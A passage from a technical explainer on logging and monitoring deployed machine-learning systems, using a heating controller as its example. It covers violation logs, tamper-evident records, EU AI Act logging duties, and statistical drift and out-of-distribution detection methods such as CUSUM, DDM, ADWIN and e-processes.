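Faults in the logging system can also produce duplicate records of a single event. If the limiter sends a record and receives no confirmation, it may send the record again. The limiter can assign each event an identifier when it clips the request, so that the log can discard duplicates without discarding separate events that look the same.

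### Missing records

An empty log may mean that the system reached no limits or that the logger has stopped. To distinguish the two, the limiter can send a message every minute with its running totals of commands and clips, even when it has clipped nothing. If the clip total rises by 20 but only 17 records arrive, three are missing. If the messages stop, the fault is in the limiter, the logger or the connection between them.

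Lost records are most misleading when the losses coincide with violations. On a cold day, heavy traffic might make the logger drop 40% of its records, so that 32 clips leave about 19 entries, almost exactly the normal count. A cap on records per minute has a similar effect because it cuts off the bursts that would most interest an operator. A running total takes almost no space, so the system can count every event even when it stores details for only some.

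The record should mark missing values as missing. If the software writes 0 °C when the outdoor sensor gives no reading, a broken sensor looks like a frost.

### Predicted errors and observed events

A violation log records events that have already happened. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "log" differently. It describes a six-stage method, from defining the scope to deployment, for producing a safety case for a learned component. As part of this method, engineers write an *erroneous behaviour log* before the system enters service. It lists errors they expect the model to make, so that they can design the surrounding system to cope with them.

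Comparing the two logs can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Suppose the engineers expected the heating controller to make excessive requests when a thermostat reads too low or when the outdoor reading is missing. For each error, they describe the pattern it should leave, such as a clip while one thermostat reads at least two degrees below its neighbours. After a month in service, they set aside the clips from very cold mornings, when the controller correctly requests more than the maximum, and match the rest against the two patterns.

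A dozen clips from around 03:00 match neither, because the thermostats agree with each other and the outdoor reading is present. The engineers eventually find that a clock update has shifted the hour-of-day input by 12 hours, so the controller heats the empty building as if it were mid-afternoon. They can now add clock errors to the list of predictions and put a check on the clock. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS to be iterative, so the engineers may also return to the safety requirements or the training data after a finding like this.

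Comparing the expected and logged frequencies of an error is also useful. If the engineers expected a low thermostat reading about once a year and the log shows one every week, they foresaw the error but underestimated the risk.

The comparison depends on how precise the predictions are. An entry that reads only "sensor or input fault" would have matched the 03:00 clips, and the engineers might have stopped investigating. Some predicted errors will never appear among the violations. For example, a thermostat that reads too high makes the controller request too little heat. The engineers would have to look for those errors in the sample of ordinary commands.

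### Logs held by several suppliers

One company may supply the boiler, another may host the controller's model in the cloud, and the building's manager may own the thermostats. Each then holds part of the record. CISA lists the variety of products, formats and suppliers as one difficulty of using AI in operational technology.

To join the parts of the log, the companies need an identifier that stays with each command through all their systems. Matching by time is less reliable. If two clocks differ by 30 seconds and the controller issues a command every nine seconds, it may pair a clip in the boiler's log with a request three or four commands away from the right one. The companies also need common units and a shared definition of "output", because the model's host may use the word to mean the request, while the boiler's maker may use it to mean the clipped command.

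These points belong in the contract, because a supplier may not keep records it hasn't promised. CISA advises operators to define AI security responsibilities in cloud contracts, including incident response and audit capabilities. It also says vendors should tell customers when they find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If the log includes the model version, an operator who learns of a fault can search old records for its effects.

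Sharing logs can create a security risk if the supplier connects to the control network to collect them. CISA prefers that the operator's network push the data out, with no lasting connection back in. An attacker who takes over the supplier's log server then has no direct route to the boiler.

### Protection against alteration

An intruder has a reason to delete evidence of misuse, and an employee who caused a fault may have one too. The simplest protection is to send each record promptly to a separate store that accepts new entries but allows no changes. Neither the monitored model nor the accounts that operate it should have permission to edit that store.

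A hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the one before it, makes changes easier to detect. If someone changes the 07:10 clip from 93.1 kW to 89 kW, the record's hash no longer matches the value stored in the next record. But a person who controls the whole store could recalculate every later hash or delete the most recent entries. To guard against this, the operator can regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of records with another organisation.

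CISA also recommends access logs for AI endpoints and a record of which identities move data out. These records may show who accessed the log and when. None of these measures corrects a record that was wrong from the start. If a loose thermometer gives a false reading, a chain will preserve that reading.

### Privacy and retention

Temperature records can reveal when a tenant is at work. CISA warns that process measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, can give insight into an organisation's activities, and a model trained on them may retain that information for longer. Chatbot logs are even more sensitive because a refused request may contain medical details or trade secrets.

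An operator can reduce the risk by replacing account names with random codes and storing the key elsewhere. It can also delete the full text of a request after a few weeks and keep the category, score and time for longer. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the refusal was correct or run the request through a new model, so the operator should review a sample first.

How long the operator should keep records depends on the comparisons they want to make. Heating follows the seasons, so last January is a better baseline for this January than last autumn is. An operator who deletes everything after six months won't have that baseline. Hourly totals take little space and seldom identify anyone in a large building, so the operator could keep them for several years after deleting the detailed records. In an office with one occupant, though, even the totals may be personal data.

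### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

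appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data to record for other systems, so a provider must work out from the article's purposes whether to store the raw request or count exposure. The institute treats drift detection as one way to do the monitoring the Act requires.

*Article 19* (RGPD website copy) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 26* (European Commission edition) places the same duty on deployers. Because each party must keep only the logs it controls, the law does not guarantee that anyone holds the complete record. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

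*Article 72*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Storing records without analysing them is therefore not enough to comply.

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For machinery, the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

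Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is in another chapter and the postponement does not name it. But it requires providers to check compliance with requirements that start only in 2027 or 2028, so it probably has little practical effect until then. The Commission is due to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

Many systems will remain outside these duties for longer. The duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they start only once a system's design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary office heating controller would probably not count as high-risk, because under the 2026 regulation a system meant solely for automation, convenience or efficiency has no safety function. A component can still qualify if its failure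 would endanger people.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart

Standards bodies are working on the detail that the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025, cover). It had reached the final-draft stage by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in September. A buyer who wants to cite the standard in a contract should check whether ISO has published the final version.

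The European draft EN 18229-1 is more closely linked to the AI Act because its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Smith reported in June 2026 that the draft was at the earlier enquiry stage. The German engineering association VDE explains that the draft covers how to choose events to log through risk management, and which events deployers need for their own monitoring. It also distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as sensor values, performance or data, from changes in external ones, such as users or the environment.

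The tenant's ice pack shows why a log needs both kinds of information. The change in the sensor value counts as internal in the draft, but its cause, the ice pack, is external. A record of who entered the room, or of a repair visit in which no loose thermometer was found, might help identify that cause.

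## Detecting a change in the violation rate

A heating controller that clips an average of 20 requests a day will clip 14 on some days and 27 on others. If it clips 32 one day, the operator has to decide whether the underlying rate has risen before looking for a cause.

Factories have long used *control charts* for this purpose. A control chart plots each day's count against a limit calculated from a baseline period. If clips occur independently and each command has the same small chance of exceeding the maximum, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A mean of 20 therefore gives a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean, which is about 33.4 in this case.

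At the normal rate, the daily count exceeds this limit about once a year. If the true rate rises to 32 a day, the count exceeds the limit on 38% of days, so the first alarm comes after 2.6 days on average. If the rate rises only to 26, the average wait is 13 days. The chart is slow to detect small changes because it tests each day separately. Five days in a row with 30 violations each would be strong evidence of a rise, but would not trigger an alarm.

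### The cumulative sum

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from successive days. The operator chooses a normal rate, λ0, and a raised rate worth detecting, λ1. For a day with *x* violations, the logarithm of the ratio between the two Poisson probabilities is:

x · ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)

The result is positive if the count fits the raised rate better and negative if it fits the normal rate better. Dividing by ln(λ1/λ0) leaves x − k, where:

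k = (λ1 − λ0) / ln(λ1/λ0)

The chart adds this difference to a running sum each day but never lets the sum fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

It raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold *h*. For a rise from 20 to 32, k is 12/ln(1.6), or about 25.5. The table shows the sum over five days with *h* = 15.

| Day | Clips | Clips minus 25.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −4.5 | 0 |
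| 2 | 18 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 33 | 7.5 | 19.5 (alarm) |

No single day exceeds 33.4, so the simpler chart never raises an alarm. Without the floor at zero, a long normal period would build up a large negative sum, which a later rise would have to cancel before it could trigger an alarm.

A fall in the count can also indicate a fault, such as a stopped logger or a thermostat that reads too high. To detect a fall, the operator can run a second sum that grows when counts are low. For a fall from 20 to 12 violations a day, the operator adds 15.7 − x to this sum each day, where x is that day's count.

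### False alarms and detection delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the *detection delay*, the time between a real change and the alarm. Statisticians usually describe a chart by its average run length, the mean time until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change.

For the CUSUM above, the average time to a false alarm is at least (λ1/λ0)^*h* days, a bound that grows exponentially with *h*. The detection delay grows only linearly with *h*, because the sum gains about 6.5 a day after the violation rate rises to 32 a day.

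| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a rise to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 110 days | About 2.2 days |
| 15 | At least 1,150 days | About 3.0 days |
| 20 | At least 33 years | About 3.7 days |

With h = 15, the CUSUM takes slightly longer than the single-day limit to detect a rise to 32, but it causes far fewer false alarms. Its advantage is clearer for smaller changes. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 26, with a threshold of about 16, has roughly one false alarm a year, like the single-day limit, but detects the rise in about 6 days instead of 13.

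R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* describes a function that searches for the settings *k* and *h*, given the two average run lengths. Operators will find it harder to decide how many needless inspections to accept in order to find a broken thermometer a day earlier.

These figures treat the baseline as known, but the operator has to estimate it. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* deals with this uncertainty. Suppose the operator counts 600 clips in 30 days and sets λ0 to 20 a day. The true rate could easily be between 18.4 and 21.6. If it is 21.6, the guaranteed average time to a false alarm at h = 15 falls from 1,150 days to about 130, although nothing about the building has changed. A longer baseline period reduces this risk.

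### Very rare violations

Violations may be so rare that the baseline period contains none, but a count of zero still sets an upper bound on the rate. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

After one day and 10,000 commands without a breach, the operator can therefore say only that the breach rate is probably below 0.03%. The faulty limiter described earlier, with about one breach every 50 days, lets through two per million commands. The operator would need 1.5 million commands without a breach, or 150 days, to bring the upper bound down to that rate. The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials, so a summer without breaches is weak evidence about the breach rate in January.

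When violations are far apart, the time between them is more useful than a daily count that is nearly always zero. If violations occur every 50 days on average, the chance that the next one follows within 2.5 days is about 5%. Two violations that close together justify an inspection, but they are not enough to conclude that the rate has risen.

### Bursts

A sticking thermometer causes a burst of clips, which breaks the Poisson model's assumption that violations occur independently. Suppose the 20 daily clips come from an average of four episodes a day, with five clips each. The mean is still 20, but the standard deviation is 10 instead of 4.5. The count then exceeds the limit of 33.4 on any day with seven or more episodes, or about once every nine days, even though the average rate hasn't changed.

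*Overdispersion*, where counts vary more than a Poisson model allows, also occurs in factories. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) applied several Poisson charts to a published set of particle counts, and overdispersion caused every chart to raise several alarms.

One remedy is to count episodes instead of clips, as the log in the previous section allows. With four episodes a day, the limit is ten. Another is to widen the limits to match the variation in the baseline. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) describes a correction by the statistician David Laney that multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant. It also notes that the corrected limits remain symmetrical, whereas overdispersed counts often have a long upper tail. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (2024) develops charts for counts that depend on earlier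 counts, using a moving average that gives recent observations more weight.

Wider limits make smaller increases harder to detect. With a mean of 20 violations and a standard deviation of 10, the three-deviation limit is 50, and a rise in the mean to 32 will seldom cause a count to cross it. Counting episodes may reveal more, but it would miss a fault that makes episodes longer without making them more frequent.

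### Daily cycles, seasons and exposure

Suppose 15 of the 20 daily clips occur between 06:00 and 09:00, when the controller warms up the building. An hourly chart based on one average for the whole day would have a limit of about 3.6 clips. It would raise an alarm almost every morning, when five clips an hour are normal. At night, when the normal rate is about 0.24 an hour, the hourly count would usually stay below the limit even if the rate rose tenfold.

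The operator can calculate an expected count for each period and compare the actual count with it. For a rise of 60%, as from 20 to 32, *k* is always about 1.28 times the expected count, so the operator can use a different *k* for each hour, weekday or season. The same adjustment handles exposure. On a day with 16,000 commands instead of 10,000, the expected count rises from 20 to 32 and *k* is 40.9, so 32 clips add nothing to the sum.

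Even a full year of data contains only one January, which may have been unusually mild. An operator could also adjust the expected count for outdoor temperature, but this may hide the extra clips if the controller has begun to respond badly to cold weather.

### Many logs at once

A company that manages 200 such buildings and puts a three-deviation limit on each will have a false alarm about every two days. To make false alarms across all 200 as rare as they were for one building, the company can raise each CUSUM threshold from 15 to about 26. This adds roughly 1.7 days to the time it takes to detect a rise from 20 to 32. The calculation is a form of the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests.

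Summing the counts across buildings would avoid the multiple tests but could hide a fault in one building. The 200 buildings together produce about 4,000 clips a day, with a standard deviation of 63, so 12 extra clips in one building are too few to detect in the total.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same effect when monitoring the quality of answers from a language model. Li simulated a mild decline in quality on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when an expensive, more accurate scorer checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic, with a Bonferroni correction, detected the decline with the same number of checks.

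Separate charts can miss a small change that affects every building, such as one caused by a faulty software update. The company could therefore also chart the total and include that chart in the correction.

### Baselines that absorb slow drift

Many operators compare the latest count with a moving average of recent days. This avoids having to choose a fixed baseline, but a fault also shifts the average. Suppose a thermometer gradually loosens, and the expected number of clips per day rises by 0.1 each day, from 20 to 32 over 120 days. On any given day, the expected count is about 1.6 above the average of the previous 30 days, far too little to cause an alarm.

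A gap between the baseline and the current data helps detect sudden changes. *FluBreaks*, a study of early epidemic detection, used a seven-week baseline and a one-week gap before the week being tested. The gap keeps the first week of an outbreak from immediately raising the baseline. But for the loosening thermometer, a one-week gap would add only 0.7 clips to the difference.

A fixed baseline would reveal the slow rise. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that a growing reference set absorbs data from after a change, which weakens later evidence. Their method keeps the reference set fixed and corrects for the repeated use of the same data. However, they also prove that the size of the reference set limits the power of any detection method that makes no assumptions about the distribution, so waiting longer cannot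 fully make up for a small baseline.

An operator can compare the violation rate with a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and with a fixed one, such as the same month last year, to detect slow changes. The operator needs to mark a break in both baselines whenever the software is updated or new limits are set.

### DDM and ADWIN

Machine-learning engineers have their own detectors for streams of errors. Each prediction adds a 1 to the stream if it was wrong and a 0 if it was right. The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) tracks the error rate since the start, p_i, and its standard deviation after *i* predictions:

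s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift when it reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

*Adaptive Windowing* (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to choose its length.

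Both methods can take a stream in which 1 means a clipped command and 0 an unclipped one. This avoids the wait for correct answers, but an alarm then means that the system has started to reach its limit more often, not that its outputs have become less accurate.

Violations are also usually much rarer than errors, which slows detection. Suppose DDM monitors a system that issues 10,000 commands a day, and the clip rate rises to 0.32% after ten days at a steady 0.2%. DDM needs about three more days to signal drift. After 100 steady days it needs about eight, because the longer history dilutes the new data. ADWIN avoids some of this dilution, but its simplest statistical bound doesn't account for how rare violations are. With that bound, ADWIN would need more than ten million commands on each side of the cut to detect the same rise. With a version that accounts for variance, it needs about eight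 days.

DDM also relies on the assumption that the error rate falls as a model learns, so a later rise above the stored minimum is a sign of drift. But the clip rate falls every summer for reasons unrelated to learning. If DDM stores its minimum in July, the normal rise in autumn can trigger a false alarm.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate assumes that someone looks at the data once, after collecting a planned number of observations. If a monitoring program repeats the test after every observation, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with 1,000 simulated sequences whose true average never changed. A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate worked when they checked it once, but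 when they kept checking as data arrived, the share of sequences with at least one false result quickly exceeded 10%.

Li found a similar problem in a realistic monitoring task. A rolling test at the 5% level, which Li describes as common industry practice, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Of its 60 apparent detections of a real change, 16 came before the change happened. Page–Hinkley, a detector closely related to CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit after careful calibration but detected a subtle change only 8% of the time.

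Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, allows a check after every observation. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and stops when the product is large enough to accept the raised rate or small enough to accept the normal one. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed rise, the two boundaries are about 18 and 0.105. In the five-day example, the product is about 0.0034 after the first two days, so the test would accept the normal rate and stop on day two, just before the rise. CUSUM in effect restarts the test whenever the evidence favours the normal rate, so it suits monitoring with no planned end.

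Wald's test also requires the operator to specify both distributions. An *e-process* needs weaker assumptions. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the violation rate is above a permitted level, ε. In the version by Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, the gambler's wealth after *t* observations is:

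M_t = (1 + λ_1(z_1 − ε)) · (1 + λ_2(z_2 − ε)) · … · (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

Here z_i is the loss on observation *i*, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The bet λ_i must lie between 0 and 1/ε, and the monitor must set it before observing z_i. If the expected loss stays at or below ε, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often someone checks. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life to at most 5%.

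With ε = 0.2% and a constant bet of 0.6, each clip multiplies the wealth by about 1.6 and each unclipped command multiplies it by 0.9988. A day with 32 clips in 10,000 commands turns one unit of wealth into about 21, enough for an alarm. A day with 20 clips turns it into about 0.07. After 100 such days, returning to one unit would take about 85 days at 32 clips a day. Timans and colleagues' bound on the delay also grows when the change comes later. Their monitor lowers its bets when the recent rate is below ε, which limits the losses.

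The delay also depends on how much evidence each observation adds. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the false-alarm level is 1% and the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.05 per observation, so detection takes about ln(100)/0.05, or 92 observations.

### Changes large enough to matter

With enough data, a test will detect a rise in the violation rate from 0.2% to 0.21%, which may not justify action. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether a model's *risk*, its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance that the operator chooses. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk from data collected before deployment. During operation, they update a lower bound on the current risk that stays valid even when checked continuously. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

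In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and then fed it distorted digits in batches of 50. They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points and repeated each test 50 times. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently set off an alarm, though people might consider that the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and allowed a five-point loss of coverage, the share of photographs for which the model's set of suggested labels included the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently caused a larger loss. Many visible changes that did the model little harm thus set off no alarm, though all the distortions were artificial.

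The method also works on a violation log, since each violation can count as a loss of 1. The heating controller's safety case sets a limit of 0.5%, and the baseline is 0.2%, so the tolerance is 0.3 percentage points and a rise to 0.32% does not trigger this alarm. "Harmful" here means only that the controller reaches its limit more often than the safety case allows.

When conditions may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the average risk since the start, which can react slowly. If the clip rate is 0.2% for 100 days and then rises to 0.6%, the overall average takes another 300 days to reach 0.5%. As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. An operator who starts a test every day with δ = 0.001 can expect an average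 of at least 1,000 days before a false alarm.

Timans and colleagues monitor the current risk instead of the overall average. In one of their tests, a model for flagging unfamiliar images received more and more of them over 1,500 steps. A monitor that compared the average loss with the limit followed the true risk well but raised many false alarms. The e-process kept false alarms within the permitted rate and followed the true risk more closely than the other methods with that guarantee. It also had the shortest delays of those methods on satellite images in which land use changed over several years. The guarantee covers each monitored setting over time, but an operator choosing among many settings would still need a correction such as Bonferroni's.

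Both methods need correct answers if the loss is a prediction error. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the answers with a second model that estimates the first model's error. The method counts how often this estimate exceeds a threshold, much like a violation count. The tests used US census data and applied income classifiers trained in one state to other states and years. The method found 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average estimated error instead found 1% of the shifts. The method's guarantee holds only if the second model does not start to overestimate errors more often after deployment.

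*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to cases where the operator has few labels. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit models by taking the monthly number of events as given, so a general rise in that number does not by itself cause an alarm. Similarly, a heating operator could check which thermostats account for the clips, and might find a local fault during a cold week.

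### When the guarantee does not apply

A guarantee against false alarms holds only if the data meet its conditions. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a betting monitor that assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. The monitor triggered adjustments to a program that corrected forecasts. They tested it with three forecasting models on five real datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity data, none of which was deliberately corrupted.

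The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data. At its nominal 5% level, it should have done so in about seven if the data had not changed. Some alarms could have been correct, since the real data may have contained genuine changes. But Han and Qu also ran the complete system 60 times on synthetic data without drift, and it raised an alarm every time. When they gave the monitor independent random scores instead, it raised an alarm in at most one run in 60. The monitor worked, but the system's scores were not exchangeable. Replacing the monitor with other recent detectors did not help.

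On the weather data, repeated false alarms also kept a strong correction switched on, and at one point the forecast error was 12 times as large as without the monitor. Han and Qu recommend reporting how often the monitor fires on clean data alongside any such guarantee.

Violation logs can break these conditions too. Timans and colleagues allow dependent observations, but they require the expected loss, given everything seen so far, to stay at or below ε. While a thermometer is stuck, the next command will almost certainly exceed the maximum, so the expected loss is above ε. In the earlier betting example, seven clips in a row are enough to raise the wealth from 1 to above 20. The resulting alarm is correct because the risk was briefly high, but an operator who wants to know whether the daily rate has changed would consider it false.

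An operator can test the detector by running it on several months of logs from a period judged normal and counting the alarms, then shuffling the records and running it again. If the alarms disappear, the order of the records caused them, probably through bursts or daily cycles. The operator can then group clips into episodes or adjust the expected counts before relying on the detector.

### How practitioners monitor

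Most teams use simpler methods. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Of these, 77% monitored their systems in production: 47% mainly with automated tools, 19% manually, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a combination of these. Fixed thresholds were common, especially for response times and model performance. Some teams also used statistical tests that compare whole distributions.

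Respondents complained of false alarms, alert fatigue and the difficulty of setting thresholds. Only 16% said they usually found and fixed a problem in less than a day, while 44% needed one to two days and most of the rest needed longer. For many teams, a detector that saves a few hours may therefore matter less than one that causes fewer needless investigations. Participants came from social media and a paid survey platform, and 35% lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not represent the industry. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited in the same paper, found that most models in production had no monitoring at all.

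Two literature reviews from the same research group point to a gap between research and practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works, 100 of them from the formal research literature. It concluded that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face, and that there are few automated tools that teams can adapt to their own systems.

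*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, all on production systems and more than half from outside academic publishing. Threshold checks were again among the most common detection methods. Only two sources monitored concept drift, probably in part because doing so requires knowing the correct answers. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. Operators choosing a detector today will therefore find little published evidence of how many false alarms it causes in a working system.

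## Detecting unusual inputs and outputs that break no limit

Suppose a software update makes the heating controller ignore the outdoor thermometer on mild days, so that it always requests about 60 kW on those days. The building overheats every mild afternoon, but the limiter does not clip these requests because they are well below the limit of 88.8 kW. It still clips about 20 requests a day on cold mornings, so the violation rate does not change.

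To find such a fault, the operator can look for unusual inputs and outputs, whether or not they break a rule. *Out-of-distribution detection* tests a single input, such as an outdoor reading of 28 °C in January. *Shift detection* tests whether the distribution of a whole batch has changed. For example, a January may have twice the usual number of freezing mornings even though no single reading is odd.

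### Judging a single input

The range check described earlier accepts an office at 15 °C on a 30 °C day, because each reading lies within its own bounds. The *Mahalanobis distance* also takes account of how the features vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training data. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how closely the features move together. Suppose outdoor readings average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 8, indoor readings average 21 °C with a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.6. On a 30 °C day, an office at 24 °C has a distance of 2.5, which is unusual but plausible, while an office at 15 °C has a distance of 6.2.

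The formula works best when the data form a single oval cloud. If the building has separate day and night settings, the data form two clouds. A point halfway between them gets a low distance even though the controller has never operated there.

Some faults produce readings that look normal one at a time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a learned controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors reliably found distorted readings and sudden changes of regime. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands were hard to detect, even though one of the detectors predicts the next state from the current state and the command, which should help expose them. A delayed reading is a real reading from a moment earlier, so its value is plausible.

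For images, developers usually measure distance between the features a neural network computes internally, because distances between raw pixels mean little. But a network learns only the features its task needs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In larger networks, restricting the distance to the most useful features raised such scores by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unusual images, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

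*Model confidence* is simpler to use. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the operator flags inputs whose highest probability is low. This measures uncertainty about which known class to choose, so it can flag familiar inputs and miss unusual ones. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may give both classes similar probabilities for a blurred photograph of a cat. It may also give an aeroplane a high probability of being a dog because the aeroplane shares some feature with dogs.

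Confidence can even grow as inputs move further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed this for a common type of network whose outputs are made up of linear pieces. Far from the data, the gap between two class scores generally grows in proportion to the distance. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 20 gives more than 99.9999%. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem for images by training the network to give low confidence far from its data.

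*Ensemble disagreement* uses several models, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and takes the variance of their outputs as the anomaly score. On an ordinary morning, five heating controllers trained this way might all request between 59 and 61 kW. In conditions that none of them has learned, their requests might range from 40 to 90 kW.

Several models can agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. An operator who treated agreement as a sign of correctness would have accepted many of these shared mistakes.

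Disagreement may also add little information beyond the models' average confidence. In the simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), where people could review only a fixed number of cases, choosing cases by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than choosing them by the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. Agreement seems more useful for estimating average accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between agreement and accuracy on two shifted image collections, although an assumption behind the method failed on both.

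### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test compares a batch from the baseline period with a recent batch. Suppose a thermostat reads too high, so the controller lowers all its requests by 3 kW. The table shows how the requests move between four bands.

| Request | Baseline | Recent | Gap between running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 kW | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| 50–60 kW | 34% | 38% | 12 points |
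| 60–70 kW | 34% | 28% | 6 points |
| Over 70 kW | 16% | 10% | 0 points |

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* uses the largest gap between the two running totals:

Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of baseline requests at or below z, and F_q(z) is the share of recent ones. Here Z is about 0.12. For two samples of *n* requests each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly 1.36·√(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for samples of 100 and 0.06 for samples of 1,000. About 260 requests in each sample are enough to detect this fault.

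The fault also lowers the number of clips from 20 a day to about 7. A chart of clips uses only those few events, whereas the KS test uses every request in the sample. The test assumes that the requests are independent, so the operator should draw both samples at random from the same hours of the day.

The *population stability index* (PSI) comes from credit scoring and compares the shares in each band:

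PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i/p_i)

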